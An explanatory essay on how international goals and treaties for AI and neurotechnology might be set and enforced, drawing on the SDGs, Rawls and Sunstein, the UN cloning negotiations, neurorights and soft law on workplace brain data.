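# Enforcing international agreements on AI and neurotechnology

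## What global goals for AI and neurotechnology would be

A global goal is an outcome that states agree to seek or avoid. Governments have agreed on such goals for poverty, disease and schooling. Some writers want them to do the same for artificial intelligence (AI) and for neurotechnology, meaning devices and methods that record or alter activity in the brain and nervous system. States would decide together which kinds of AI and brain enhancement the world should develop and which it should not, at least for now.

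One version of the idea comes from Emerj's *The SDGs of Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the website of a firm that researches business uses of AI. The "SDGs" are the Sustainable Development Goals, adopted by the United Nations (UN) in 2015, and "strong" AI roughly means AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence. The essay has no byline or date, but Daniel Faggella, the firm's founder and chief executive, almost certainly wrote it, since he makes the same argument in the same vocabulary in a companion piece, Emerj's *The International Governance of AI*. Both pieces probably date from the second half of 2019 or later, because Faggella mentions Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, announced in July 2019, in the companion piece, and Emerj lists the SDG essay directly above it in what looks like reverse date order.

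### The proposal

Faggella argues that the existing goals mostly aim to relieve suffering, for example by reducing hunger, which few people oppose. They offer no guidance on what human beings should become once technology can change their minds, or on what kinds of machine intelligence should exist beside them. He describes futures that some people would welcome and others would dread. People might spend most of their lives in virtual worlds, connected through their brains. A conscious superintelligence (an AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks) might spread across the galaxy. States might ban brain augmentation everywhere and limit AI, so that present-day humans stay the most advanced intelligence on Earth for as long as possible. Or some countries might ban augmentation while others promote it, and the species would split. Faggella expects nations, parties and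 religious groups to come into conflict over these choices unless they agree on a direction.

In the first part of his two-part remedy, states would sort scenarios into "probably beneficial" and "probably detrimental" ones, which he calls setting "North Star" goals. He does not expect them to find a single end goal. In the companion essay, they would work backwards from values for the very distant future to scenarios 100 to 200 years away, then to scenarios 20 to 60 years away, and finally to the policies that countries would need today.

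The other part is a shared system of "transparency" and "steering". Transparency means that an international body sets standards for lawful development and can find out who is breaking them. Steering means directing the world's research toward the agreed priorities. In the companion essay, Faggella also uses the word for keeping the map of good and bad futures up to date. He concedes that transparency would be hard, because inspectors can't read the code on every computer in the world, especially computers that never connect to a network. They would have to watch proxies, which are easier to observe than code and indicate what someone is building, but he doesn't specify which proxies would work.

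Faggella calls the whole plan "unreasonably optimistic", and in the companion essay he describes agreement on preferable futures as "probably impossible". He expects the countries and companies that lead in these technologies to resist international governance, to push for speed, and to demand permanent seats in any governing body that emerges. Weaker countries would want slower development and a share of the research. Some leading companies might start to support regulation once it looked inevitable, to gain an advantage over competitors.

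Faggella's premises create a harder problem than the politics. He assumes that people always act in their own interest and cooperate only while it benefits them. If that is right, a shared goal achieves very little by itself, because a country that signs up will drop it as soon as a forbidden system looks worth building. He recognizes this and calls for an international order that "hedges directly against selfish motives", but he does not design one.

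In *Reliable Artificial Intelligence*, Nunes and Nunes (2024) more modestly propose that the UN consider making trustworthy AI an 18th Sustainable Development Goal. Their proposal depends on the UN's goals being a good model, but not on any view about life after humanity.

### How the Sustainable Development Goals work

In September 2015, after more than two years of consultation, governments adopted 17 goals and 169 targets in the UN General Assembly's *Transforming our world* (2015) to guide policy from 2016 to 2030. A goal names a broad aim, such as good health. A target specifies part of that aim, often with a number and a date, and an indicator is the statistic used to measure a country's progress. For example, one target is that every country should aim for no more than 25 deaths before the age of five per 1,000 live births by 2030, and its indicator is the under-five mortality rate.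 The United Nations (2026) counted 134 countries that had met this target by 2024 and expected six more to do so by 2030.

Setting up a way to measure progress on the Sustainable Development Goals took far longer than setting the goals. The UN Statistics Division's *SDG Indicators* lists 234 different indicators, or 251 entries, because some serve more than one target. Statisticians refine the list every year, and in 2020 they made 36 major changes to it. In 2016 the UN had data for only about half of the indicators. By October 2025 it had data for 232 of the 234, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). The indicators mostly cover subjects, like child mortality, that governments had counted for decades, but nobody has an equivalent statistic for whether a kind of intelligence is "probably beneficial".

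Governments also kept control of the reviews. The UN Secretary-General noted in a report on follow-up that they described the review system as voluntary when they created it. A participating government writes a "voluntary national review" of its own progress and presents it at the High-level Political Forum, which meets at the UN every July. It faces no penalty for a poor review or for skipping one. In the resolution, the UN General Assembly also promised to respect "national policies and priorities" and reaffirmed every state's full sovereignty over its economic activity.

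Progress on the SDGs has been patchy. IISD's *Secretary-General's SDG Progress Report Urges Building on Proven Successes* (2026) gives the UN's latest figures. Of the 139 targets with enough data to show a trend, the world is on track or making moderate progress on 36%, and making only marginal progress on 49%. These figures describe the state of the world, but determining whether the goals changed what governments did requires a comparison with what they would have done anyway.

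### AI chips, data centres and devices that read the brain

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a network, the developer runs text, images or practice tasks through it, measures how far the output falls short, slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce the shortfall, and repeats. This takes a vast amount of processing, usually called compute and counted in operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb estimates a language model's training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of word fragments in the training text. By this rule, training a network with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion word fragments takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

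AI chips are processors that do many of these calculations at once. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At the lower speed, one chip would take almost 500 years to complete the training run above, while 10,000 chips working together would take about two and a half weeks. Developers therefore install thousands of chips in data centres, which are buildings with fast links between the machines, heavy-duty cooling and a very large electricity supply. After training, the same chips can run the finished system for its users, so someone who finds a building full of chips cannot tell from that alone what its owner is doing with them.

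Chips are an obvious candidate for the proxy that Faggella left unnamed. Anyone can copy code for almost nothing, but chips are physical objects that are expensive and use a lot of electricity. Their owners are also concentrated in a few places. According to *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by the UN's expert AI Advisory Body, developing countries hosted none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large AI models.

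Some neurotechnology devices require surgery, and others rest on the skin and pick up signals from outside. *Innovations Dialogue 2025*, the record of a November 2025 conference run by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), covers both. In medicine, people with paralysis can use a brain–computer interface, a device that turns nervous-system signals into commands, to move a robotic limb or steer a wheelchair. Others use one to communicate. Consumers can buy headbands that track sleep and earbuds that measure attention. Implants pick up clearer signals, but wearables are the bigger business. UNIDIR quotes estimates that the market for wearables will be about 17 times the size of the market for implants in 2034.

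AI is further along than neurotechnology and is advancing faster. By late 2026, general-purpose AI systems can do long stretches of professional work, such as writing and testing software, with little supervision, and their abilities change from month to month. Superintelligence does not exist yet. In neurotechnology, researchers have inferred what a person has seen and decoded inner speech, but UNIDIR reported that such abilities remained in the laboratory. It also reported that the wearable devices people control deliberately were still slow, noisy and inaccurate. Faggella expected extremely powerful AI and human cognitive enhancement to become viable in the same period, around 2040 to 2060, but AI of that kind now looks likely to arrive well before enhancement does.

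Still, a device can be useful to an employer without decoding thoughts. "Passive" interfaces monitor attention, stress or fatigue while the wearer takes no deliberate action, so workplace monitoring is a realistic subject for a rule.

### A goal, a rule, compliance and effect

Discussions of international agreements often don't distinguish between a goal, a rule, compliance with the rule, and the rule's effect. The example "no employer may read workers' brain data" shows how they differ.

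The goal behind it is to keep workers' thoughts and feelings private from their employers. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026), an essay from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), traces concern about mental privacy to the ethicists Ienca and Andorno, who proposed a set of "neurorights" because they thought existing human rights left gaps. Governments could endorse this goal, but none could clearly break it, because it does not specify who must do what.

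"No employer may read workers' brain data" is a rule because it identifies who has the duty and what they must not do. Whoever drafts it has to settle points that the goal left open, such as what counts as brain data. Suppose a headband company keeps the recordings from a mine's drivers and sends the mine only a daily fatigue score. The mine has still read brain data under the definition that the ethicist Damian Eke gave at the UNIDIR conference, which includes data derived from the raw signals. A rule that covered only "recordings" would have allowed this. Treaties mainly create duties for states, so in practice the treaty rule would be that each state must forbid its employers to read workers' brain data. That rule could fail because a state never passes the law or because employers ignore it.

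Compliance is conduct that matches a rule, while effect is the difference the rule makes to conduct, compared with what would have happened without it. A rule can have full compliance and no effect. Suppose two countries, each with 1,000 trucking firms, ban firms from monitoring drivers' brains. In the first country, no firm has ever done this or wanted to, so compliance is 100% and the effect is zero. In the second, 200 firms were doing it before the ban, and afterward 150 stop and 50 continue in secret. Compliance there is only 95%, but if all 200 would otherwise have continued, the ban changed what 150 firms do.

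Even if a rule changes what firms do, it may not serve the goal. The 150 firms could obey the rule and still install cameras that estimate fatigue from drivers' faces, leaving the drivers with no more privacy than before.

The figure of 134 countries that have met the child mortality target also needs careful interpretation, because many rich countries were below 25 deaths per 1,000 long before 2015. Their success is no evidence that the target had any effect. High compliance with an AI treaty would be just as ambiguous, since states tend to sign rules that require what they already do.

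### Why no one can simply impose the rule

Inside a country, a driver whose employer broke the ban could complain to a regulator, the regulator could go to court, and the court could fine the firm whether or not the firm agreed. States have no such authority above them. The usual comparison is with an argument by the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes that people without a common power over them cannot rely on one another's promises.

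The UN does not fill that role. Its General Assembly can only make recommendations on matters like these. The International Court of Justice can decide disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. The Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto this, including the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. Treaties are binding, but generally only on the states that choose to join them.

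*The case for global governance of AI* (Coeckelbergh, 2024) argues on moral grounds that AI needs a global approach because its risks cross borders. That may well be right, but showing that a global authority is needed does not establish one. The UN AI Advisory Body found a "global governance deficit" in which compliance often rests on goodwill. Of the seven prominent non-UN AI initiatives it examined, seven countries belonged to all and 118 belonged to none. Its proposals included a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a small UN office, none of which could compel a government to act.

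States that want a global goal to be met have to agree on matters that a national legislature can mostly take for granted. They have to choose whose goal to adopt, because a government that sees fatigue monitoring as road safety will want a different one from a government that sees it as an intrusion. They also have to decide how binding to make it. A declaration is easy to sign but also easy to ignore, while a treaty may deter the countries that matter most. Finally, they need someone to check compliance, which is hard to do by physical inspection alone. An inspector who searches a depot for headbands will not find the software that draws inferences from the headbands' data on a server abroad.

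Rival states also need a reason to agree. Limits on collecting brain data at work may be fairly easy to agree on, since a country probably loses little by accepting them. With AI, each side may fear that the other will cheat and gain a military lead. If a state violates the agreement, the others need a response that harms the violator more than it harms them, and the will to use it. The agreement also has to remain effective as governments and devices change. For example, a ban that mentions only headbands would do little to protect a worker whose earbuds pick up the same signals.

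## Whose values decide what counts as a good outcome

It may seem that governments have to settle their values before they can settle a rule on something like fatigue monitoring. The argument for this runs as follows:

1. A goal presupposes a view of which outcomes are good.
2. States and peoples hold different views on that.
3. Binding a state to values it rejects is unfair, or will not last.
4. So a binding global goal needs either shared values or a rule that states can accept without sharing them.

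A goal presupposes some view of good outcomes, but that view may be very narrow. States that ban a single practice only have to agree that this practice is bad. They don't have to rank whole futures, as Faggella's "North Star" goals would require. In *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger urges the European Union (EU) to push for a binding global charter, and he suggests that mistrustful states find common ground by starting with the worst scenarios. But which scenarios count as worst also depends on values. Metzinger would ban, until 2050, research that aims at conscious machines or knowingly risks creating them, because such machines might suffer in vast numbers. A government that cares only about human suffering has little reason to agree to that ban. Metzinger thinks it would be dishonest to assume that states can achieve either the charter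 or the ban in a realistic time frame.

States disagree about what counts as a good outcome, but a government's position is not always its people's view and may have little to do with values. *Delivering Responsible Neurotechnologies Governance* (Andrew, 2025) warns that governments could use neural monitoring to detect dissent or enforce ideological conformity. If such a government opposed a ban on reading minds, its objection would be very weak evidence of what its citizens value. Other disagreements arise because some countries are behind others. The weaker countries that want slower development in the Emerj essay, for example, might well want speed if they were ahead. Money or shared technology can often settle such conflicts, but it is much harder to pay a government to permit what it regards as killing.

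The claim about unfairness holds only within limits. Few people would think it unfair to hold a state to a ban on slavery that its rulers reject. The American philosopher John Rawls, whose work shaped much of this debate, was concerned with disagreement among "reasonable" people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, these are people who will offer fair terms and keep to them, even when this means giving up some of their own interests, as long as others do the same.

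Whether an agreement can last without shared values is a factual question. Rawls (1987), in *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, argued that institutions that people justify by self-interest or group interest alone are a mere *modus vivendi*, a truce that depends on lucky circumstances. When the balance of power shifts, the stronger side may stop keeping it. This is a serious worry with AI, where one country's lead can change within months. Still, a fragile agreement could be worth having if it held through a dangerous decade. A state that rejects the values behind a treaty can usually stay out of it, so disagreement over values more often leaves a treaty without the countries it most needs than causes it to break down later.

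### Human rights as a common base

One answer is that states already share enough values, since every UN member has ratified at least one of the main human rights treaties. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) describes human rights as a "morality of the depths", a set of especially important claims with widespread support, but not the whole of AI ethics. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel makes a similar case about which principles AI systems should follow, and his reasoning also applies to what states should aim for. He points out that African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thinkers have all found their own justifications for human rights, and that efforts to enforce these rights have had some success in curbing state violence.

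A common objection is that human rights are Western ideas that nobody should impose elsewhere. Rawls responded by shortening the list of rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his international list includes subsistence, security, personal property, formal equality before the law, freedom from slavery, protection of ethnic groups from genocide and some liberty of conscience. It leaves out the right to vote. Rawls thought that "decent" societies could accept this list. These societies are neither liberal nor aggressive, and their rulers genuinely consult the groups they govern. *Overlapping Consensus View of Human Rights* (Herr, 2022) defends a reading of Rawls on which such societies help to set the terms.

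The drawback of a shorter list is that it settles fewer questions. Gabriel describes a similar trade-off. Negative rights, such as the right not to be harmed, have wide support but limited scope, while positive rights to goods and services offer more guidance but have less support. Liberty of conscience, which is on Rawls's list, would plausibly forbid a state from scanning its citizens' brains for heresy, but nothing on the list settles whether a state may subsidise memory implants or build a superintelligence. This gap seems more serious than the rights' Western origin, since global goals like Faggella's are mostly about what to build. Gabriel notes that the list could grow, because human rights protect people against "standard threats" and technology can create new ones, but each addition would need fresh agreement.

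### Different reasons for the same principles

Rawls's solution for a divided society was an overlapping consensus, in which everyone endorses the same political principles, each for reasons drawn from their own beliefs. For example, the Catholic Church endorsed religious freedom at the Second Vatican Council because of a human dignity that it believes God revealed, and an atheist can endorse the same freedom for secular reasons. Unlike the parties to a truce, people in an overlapping consensus would keep to the principles even if their group became powerful enough to abandon them.

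For AI, the best evidence of an overlapping consensus on values is the similarity among published codes of ethics. Gabriel cites a 2019 survey by Jobin and colleagues, who compared 84 documents and found convergence on transparency, justice and fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility, and privacy. But they found substantial disagreement about what the principles meant and how to apply them. People who endorse "fairness", for instance, may only want AI systems to be free of bias, or they may also care about who gains and loses from the technology. Private companies produced the largest share of the codes, and Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia were under-represented. Gabriel concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus "may be premature". He thinks a real one would have to include all cultures, give concrete guidance, and keep people's support once they had seen the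 principles in practice.

Applying Rawls to AI treaties raises a deeper difficulty. He developed the idea for a liberal democracy, whose citizens share a constitution and a political history. When he extended his theory to the world, he wrote about "peoples", who accept fair terms with one another, and contrasted them with states that seek territory, converts or greater relative economic strength. The agreement of the leading AI powers matters most, and if they are states in this sense, his theory offers less help with them than with other governments.

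### Agreement on a rule without a theory behind it

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) argued that judges who disagree about justice manage to decide cases together by making "incompletely theorized agreements", in which they agree on a result and a modest reason for it without settling deeper principles. People can support protecting endangered species because they value nature for its own sake, because they want stable ecosystems, or because an obscure species might yield a medicine. They can accept a speed limit of 60 miles an hour without any theory of punishment.

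Sunstein distinguished agreements on particulars from agreements on principles that leave the cases open. For example, people can favour racial equality and still disagree about affirmative action. He accepted Rawls's point that people who disagree on particulars can sometimes agree on abstractions, but he was more interested in the reverse. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995), an article based on the same idea, describes how judges who disagree on an abstraction move to something more particular. A negotiator could do the same by dropping a dispute about "human dignity" and asking whether an employer may fire a worker who refuses to wear a headband.

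In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI policy. They considered two groups of researchers, one worried about present harms such as discrimination and the other about far more capable future systems. Both groups could support limits on AI disinformation or on opaque tools for influencing citizens, though for different reasons. Stix and Maas didn't propose such agreements between rival states, but they cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as the result of one.

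They also identified ways it can go wrong. The parties may not know which new development will break the agreement because they never explored their disagreement, and AI produces new developments constantly. A quick deal can also cut short a debate that would have led everyone to a better policy. The worst outcome, in their view, is agreement on a vague phrase such as "responsible AI development", which hides the dispute and changes no policy.

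Sunstein's model has another weakness when applied to states. Judges have to reach a decision that the losing party must obey, but governments can leave a negotiation without an agreement.

### A fair procedure

States that can't agree on values or particular rules might still agree on a fair way to choose. Gabriel considers Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. He thinks they would probably want AI to be safe, would rule out uses that benefit nobody, and might insist on human control and on benefits for the world's poorest. The thought experiment is a useful test of whether a rule favours its author. But the United States and China already know their own interests and positions, and they have no duty to follow principles they would have chosen without that knowledge.

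Actual votes can produce obligations, but they have their own problems. Suppose that three equal blocs of states vote on brain enhancement and rank the options like this:

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Worldwide ban | Each state decides | Shared access for all |
| B | Each state decides | Shared access for all | Worldwide ban |
| C | Shared access for all | Worldwide ban | Each state decides |

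Two of the three blocs prefer a ban to national choice, two prefer national choice to shared access, and two prefer shared access to a ban. Whichever option wins, a majority preferred another, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet discovered this kind of cycle. The economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet even a few mild conditions in every case.

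Someone also has to decide who votes. The UN AI Advisory Body found that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, belonged to none of the seven AI initiatives it sampled. It argued that rules must be global to prevent a "race to the bottom" on safety and rights. These countries did have a say in UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, which the count excluded, but not in the smaller initiatives. Including them in those initiatives would make the process fairer, but it would not oblige the countries with the most advanced AI to accept the outcome.

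### The UN cloning talks, 2001 to 2005

The UN has already tried to write a global rule for a technology that raises the question of what human beings should become. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty banning reproductive cloning, which produces a baby genetically identical to an existing person. They left out therapeutic cloning, in which scientists create a cloned embryo and destroy it to obtain cells for research or treatment. According to the *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003) by the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group, the two governments recognised that a broader ban could not succeed.

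A United Nations press release records that India's delegate told the General Assembly's Legal Committee in 2003 that all states agreed on banning reproductive cloning, meaning the cloning of babies. But by then there were two rival drafts. Costa Rica and 44 other countries, including the United States, wanted a treaty against all human cloning. Belgium and 13 others, including China, Japan and the United Kingdom, wanted to ban reproductive cloning and let each state ban, suspend or regulate other human cloning, as UN News (2003) reported. In November 2003 the committee postponed the matter by a single vote. A year later the two sides gave up on a treaty and agreed to work on a declaration.

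The main votes come from the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* and from the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005):

| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2003 | Postpone the issue for two years | 80 | 79 | 15 |
| February 2005 | Change which text the committee votes on first | 69 | 39 | 39 |
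| February 2005 | Add a sentence naming reproductive cloning as contrary to human dignity | 59 | 47 | 41 |
| February 2005 | Recommend the declaration | 71 | 35 | 43 |
| March 2005 | Adopt the declaration in the General Assembly | 84 | 34 | 37 |

In the declaration, the General Assembly asked states to ban all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as" they conflict with human dignity and the protection of human life. Governments read this condition in opposite ways. The British delegate thought the wording could amount to a call for a total ban, and voted no. South Africa abstained, reasoning that therapeutic cloning protects human life and so did not conflict with the text. Several states, including the United Kingdom and South Korea, said the declaration would not change their policies (United Nations, 2005). Norway prohibited both reproductive and therapeutic cloning at home but still voted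 no, because the text didn't have everyone's support.

The Belgian draft was very close to what Sunstein recommends. It banned the one act everybody opposed and left the status of the embryo alone. It failed because its opponents did not regard leaving the question alone as neutral. Nigeria's delegate said therapeutic cloning sacrificed one life to serve another. On that view, a treaty that left it to national choice would have tolerated killing. This is probably why 47 states voted against a sentence condemning the cloning of babies, since singling out one kind of cloning suggested the other was acceptable. There may also have been a tactical reason. Everyone wanted the ban on cloning babies, so supporters of a total ban would have lost their best bargaining chip by agreeing to it separately.

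The other answers also fail in this case. Both sides appealed to human dignity. South Korea's delegate, for example, argued that therapeutic cloning affirmed dignity by relieving suffering. Every UN member could take part in the procedure, but the losing states did not feel bound by the result. The outcome also depended on counting states rather than people. China and India voted no, and in 2005 they had about 2.4 billion inhabitants between them, far more than the 84 states in favour combined.

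A narrow agreement on cloning was possible elsewhere. In 1998 members of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, began signing a binding protocol that forbids creating a human being genetically identical to another. Its drafters left each state to define "human being", which let governments with different views of the embryo sign the same rule. Even so, neither Germany nor the United Kingdom joined.

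### One state bans enhancement and its rival subsidises it

One state might ban implants that improve a healthy person's memory because it thinks the ordinary human mind is worth preserving, while its rival subsidises them because it sees forgetting as a defect that medicine should fix.

A state that bans implants and a state that subsidizes them could both accept a human rights rule against coercion, under which nobody may force an implant on anyone or make one a condition of keeping a job. Andrew suggests that such involuntary use could violate freedom of conscience. But people could also use rights arguments to object to either state's policy. Someone who believes in "cognitive liberty", the right to control one's own mind, could object to the ban. Someone concerned with equality could object to the subsidy if only some citizens benefited, since Andrew warns that unequal access to enhancement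 could create a new kind of social stratification.

An overlapping consensus would require a principle that both states rank above their own view of enhancement. The most likely candidate is the first of Rawls's principles for peoples, that each should respect the others' independence. Each state would then leave the other alone, but this works only as long as one state's choice leaves the other free to keep its own. A vote would achieve less, because the losing state would have no more reason to comply than the states that lost the 2005 vote had.

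Sunstein's method gives the two states the most to agree on. They could prohibit implants for children, require long safety trials, publish the results of failures, and forbid sales into the state with the ban. They could also outlaw any device that lets its maker alter the user's mind without consent. The state with the ban could accept these rules because they limit enhancement, and its rival could accept them because they protect public trust in its programme.

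None of these rules limits the number of enhanced adults, which may be what the first state fears most. A cloned embryo in a British laboratory did not make Costa Rica poorer or less safe, but a rival with 100,000 engineers who learn twice as fast might make its neighbour both. The neighbour would then be under pressure to drop its ban, whatever its values were. So the two states could probably agree on how to carry out enhancement, but an agreement on how much of it to allow would have to address their rivalry as well as their values.

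### Do people need new rights over their minds?

Much of the debate about values in neurotechnology concerns "neurorights". In 2017 Ienca and Andorno proposed rights to cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity (a person's sense of being the same person over time). The Neurorights Foundation, which the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste co-founded, instead lists mental privacy, personal identity, free will, fair access to mental augmentation, and protection from bias. Supporters argue that existing law was not written for devices that can pick up signals a person never chose to reveal. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and its Supreme Court later applied the amendment to data from a consumer headset.

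The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz argued in 2022 that campaigners should stop promoting the new rights, because the Neurorights Foundation's list treated the brain as more exceptional than it is and adding rights too freely devalues the ones people have. Andrew takes a position between Bublitz and the campaigners. Article 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights already protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion, including beliefs that a person never expresses, but Andrew finds gaps in the law beneath it. For instance, it is unclear whether brain signals count as medical data, biometric data or something new, and ordinary consent rules fit badly when people can't control which signals they give off. He thinks existing frameworks may need to develop to treat mental privacy as a fundamental right.

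Other critics question the cultural assumptions behind the lists. Karen Herrera-Ferrá and colleagues argued in 2023 that an international consensus on neurorights would have to take account of how different cultures understand the mind and the person. The lists give this argument some support, because they include "free will" and "personal identity", which are contested ideas even within Western philosophy. Some Buddhist traditions deny that there is a lasting self to protect. A right to "fair access to mental augmentation" also assumes that augmentation is a benefit to be shared. The state that bans memory implants could not accept that right without giving up its position.

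Existing rights look like the better starting point for a global goal. Many states already have a legal duty to respect freedom of thought, and courts can extend it to new devices case by case, while a new right needs ratification, which some states will skip. In 2025, UNESCO's members based their non-binding Recommendation on neurotechnology on existing human rights. Mental privacy is the strongest candidate for a new right because governments can support it for many reasons, from religious freedom to the protection of state secrets.

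### What governments say AI governance is for

The major powers describe the purpose of AI governance differently. In January 2025 President Trump made it US policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. That September his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to establish centralised control of AI, and he repeated this in New Delhi in February 2026.

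In its July 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan, China's government described AI as a potential "international public good", stressed national sovereignty and development, and offered to share the technology with poorer countries. The EU gives individual rights a more central place. The stated purpose of its AI Act is to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, strongly protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and support innovation.

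No single government speaks for the global South, but its governments repeatedly raise access and representation. In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, India and China, called for the UN to take the central role in AI governance and for developing countries to get fairer access to the technology. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the members of a new scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

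These positions partly fit Faggella's prediction that leading countries would resist international governance and weaker ones would seek it. The United States fits well, but China, also a leading AI power, publicly argues for a larger UN role. Self-interest could also explain China's position, since it has many allies in the General Assembly and its emphasis on sovereignty would leave its domestic use of AI largely free from outside interference. Governments can make such statements without giving anything up, so the statements are weak evidence of what they would accept if a rule required a sacrifice.

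Governments with such different aims can still sign the same text. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, which promoted secure and trustworthy AI through voluntary measures. This is the kind of broad agreement that Stix and Maas warned about, because each government can interpret "trustworthy" as it likes. Presidents Biden and Xi were more specific when they met in November 2024 and affirmed that human beings, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither had to accept the other's view of what AI is for or give up a system he was known to want.

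## What makes an international goal binding

The statement by Presidents Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons was specific, but it was not a treaty, so if either country later let an AI system decide on a launch, it would break only a political promise. A treaty would not necessarily be much better, because governments can write one so loosely that almost any conduct satisfies it. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) therefore splits legal force into three properties, each of which a rule can have to varying degrees.

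Obligation is the extent to which a rule binds a state under international law. A state that breaks a legal obligation owes reparation to the states it has injured, and they may respond with measures such as withdrawing their own concessions. If the text is non-binding, other states can complain and apply political pressure, but they have no legal claim. Drafters can also weaken an obligation through the treaty's own terms. Most arms control treaties, for example, let a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests.

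Precision is how clearly a rule specifies the conduct it requires. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is precise, while "do not drive recklessly" leaves someone to decide what counts as reckless. Within a country, a court usually decides, but between states the decision usually falls to the state whose conduct is in question, so vagueness does more damage in international rules. A precise rule isn't always stricter, though. Drivers who normally go at 50 might slow down for a sign that says "drive slowly" but not for a limit of 55.

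Delegation means giving a third party the authority to interpret the rule, apply it, settle disputes or make further rules. The weakest form is negotiation between the parties, and the strongest is a court that private citizens can approach directly and whose judgments bind the parties.

Strictly speaking, only obligation makes a rule binding. Precision determines how much the obligation requires in a particular case, and delegation determines who decides whether a state has met it. Abbott and colleagues left compliance out of all three definitions so that researchers could ask whether legal force improves compliance.

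### One rule on brain data in four forms

The rule about employers and brain data shows how the properties can vary separately.

| Form | Wording | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspiration | States hope to see workers' mental privacy respected. | Low | Low | Low |
| Detailed recommendation | States should forbid employers to collect workers' brain recordings or any score calculated from them. | Low | High | Low |
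| Vague treaty | Each party shall take appropriate measures to protect workers' mental privacy. | High | Low | Low |
| Vague treaty with a court | The same duty, but any worker may take a party to an international court whose judgments bind it. | High | Low | High |

Suppose again that a headband company gives a mine a daily fatigue score for each driver. The national government could allow this without contradicting the aspiration. Allowing it would clearly go against the detailed recommendation, but no other state would have a legal claim. Under the vague treaty, other states might have a claim, and the government could reply that it considered the privacy leaflet it had sent employers an appropriate measure. A court could reject that reply, and after a few judgments the vague duty might become quite exact.

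European competition law began with a very general treaty prohibition on agreements that distorted competition, which judges and officials developed into a detailed body of law. A vague rule can therefore have more force than its wording suggests when a strong court applies it. Precision and delegation also conflict to some extent. *The Concept of International Delegation* points out that high precision may indicate low delegation, presumably because detailed drafting leaves less for a court or other third party to decide.

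### Goals and recommendations without a legal duty

The Sustainable Development Goals are low on obligation because they create no legal duty, and low on delegation because each government reviews itself. Their precision varies. The target on child mortality includes a number and a date, which many other targets lack.

The best evidence on whether this arrangement changes what governments do comes from a 2022 paper by the political scientist Frank Biermann and colleagues, *Scientific evidence on the political impact of the Sustainable Development Goals*. They assessed more than 3,000 studies from 2016 to early 2021 and found that the goals had mainly changed how governments and organisations talked about sustainable development, and had rarely changed laws or budgets.

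This is fairly discouraging for anyone who wants to use the goals as a model for AI. But the studies covered only the first third of a 15-year programme, and officials may change how they talk before they change what they fund. The review also can't show that a treaty would have done better. Governments would hardly have accepted 169 targets as legal duties, so the alternative was probably a much shorter list or nothing.

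Neurotechnology has more detailed soft law (agreed norms that create no legal duty). In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted a recommendation with nine principles, including safeguarding "personal brain data" and watching for misuse. The OECD expects members to do their utmost to follow its recommendations, but they are not legally required to.

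UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, took the subject to a far larger group of states. Its members adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It is not legally binding, as Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* notes, but it is specific about several things that governments should do. The national UNESCO commissions of Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom set them out in a guide published in January 2026:

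- Workplace neurotechnology should be strictly voluntary. Workers should opt in, be able to opt out at any time, and have a say in the decision to introduce it.
- Employers should not use neural data for purposes that workers have not agreed to, or share it outside the business without their explicit approval.
- Healthy children should not receive neurotechnology that merely improves their performance.
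- Nobody should use neurotechnology to enforce political conformity or to monitor mental states unlawfully.

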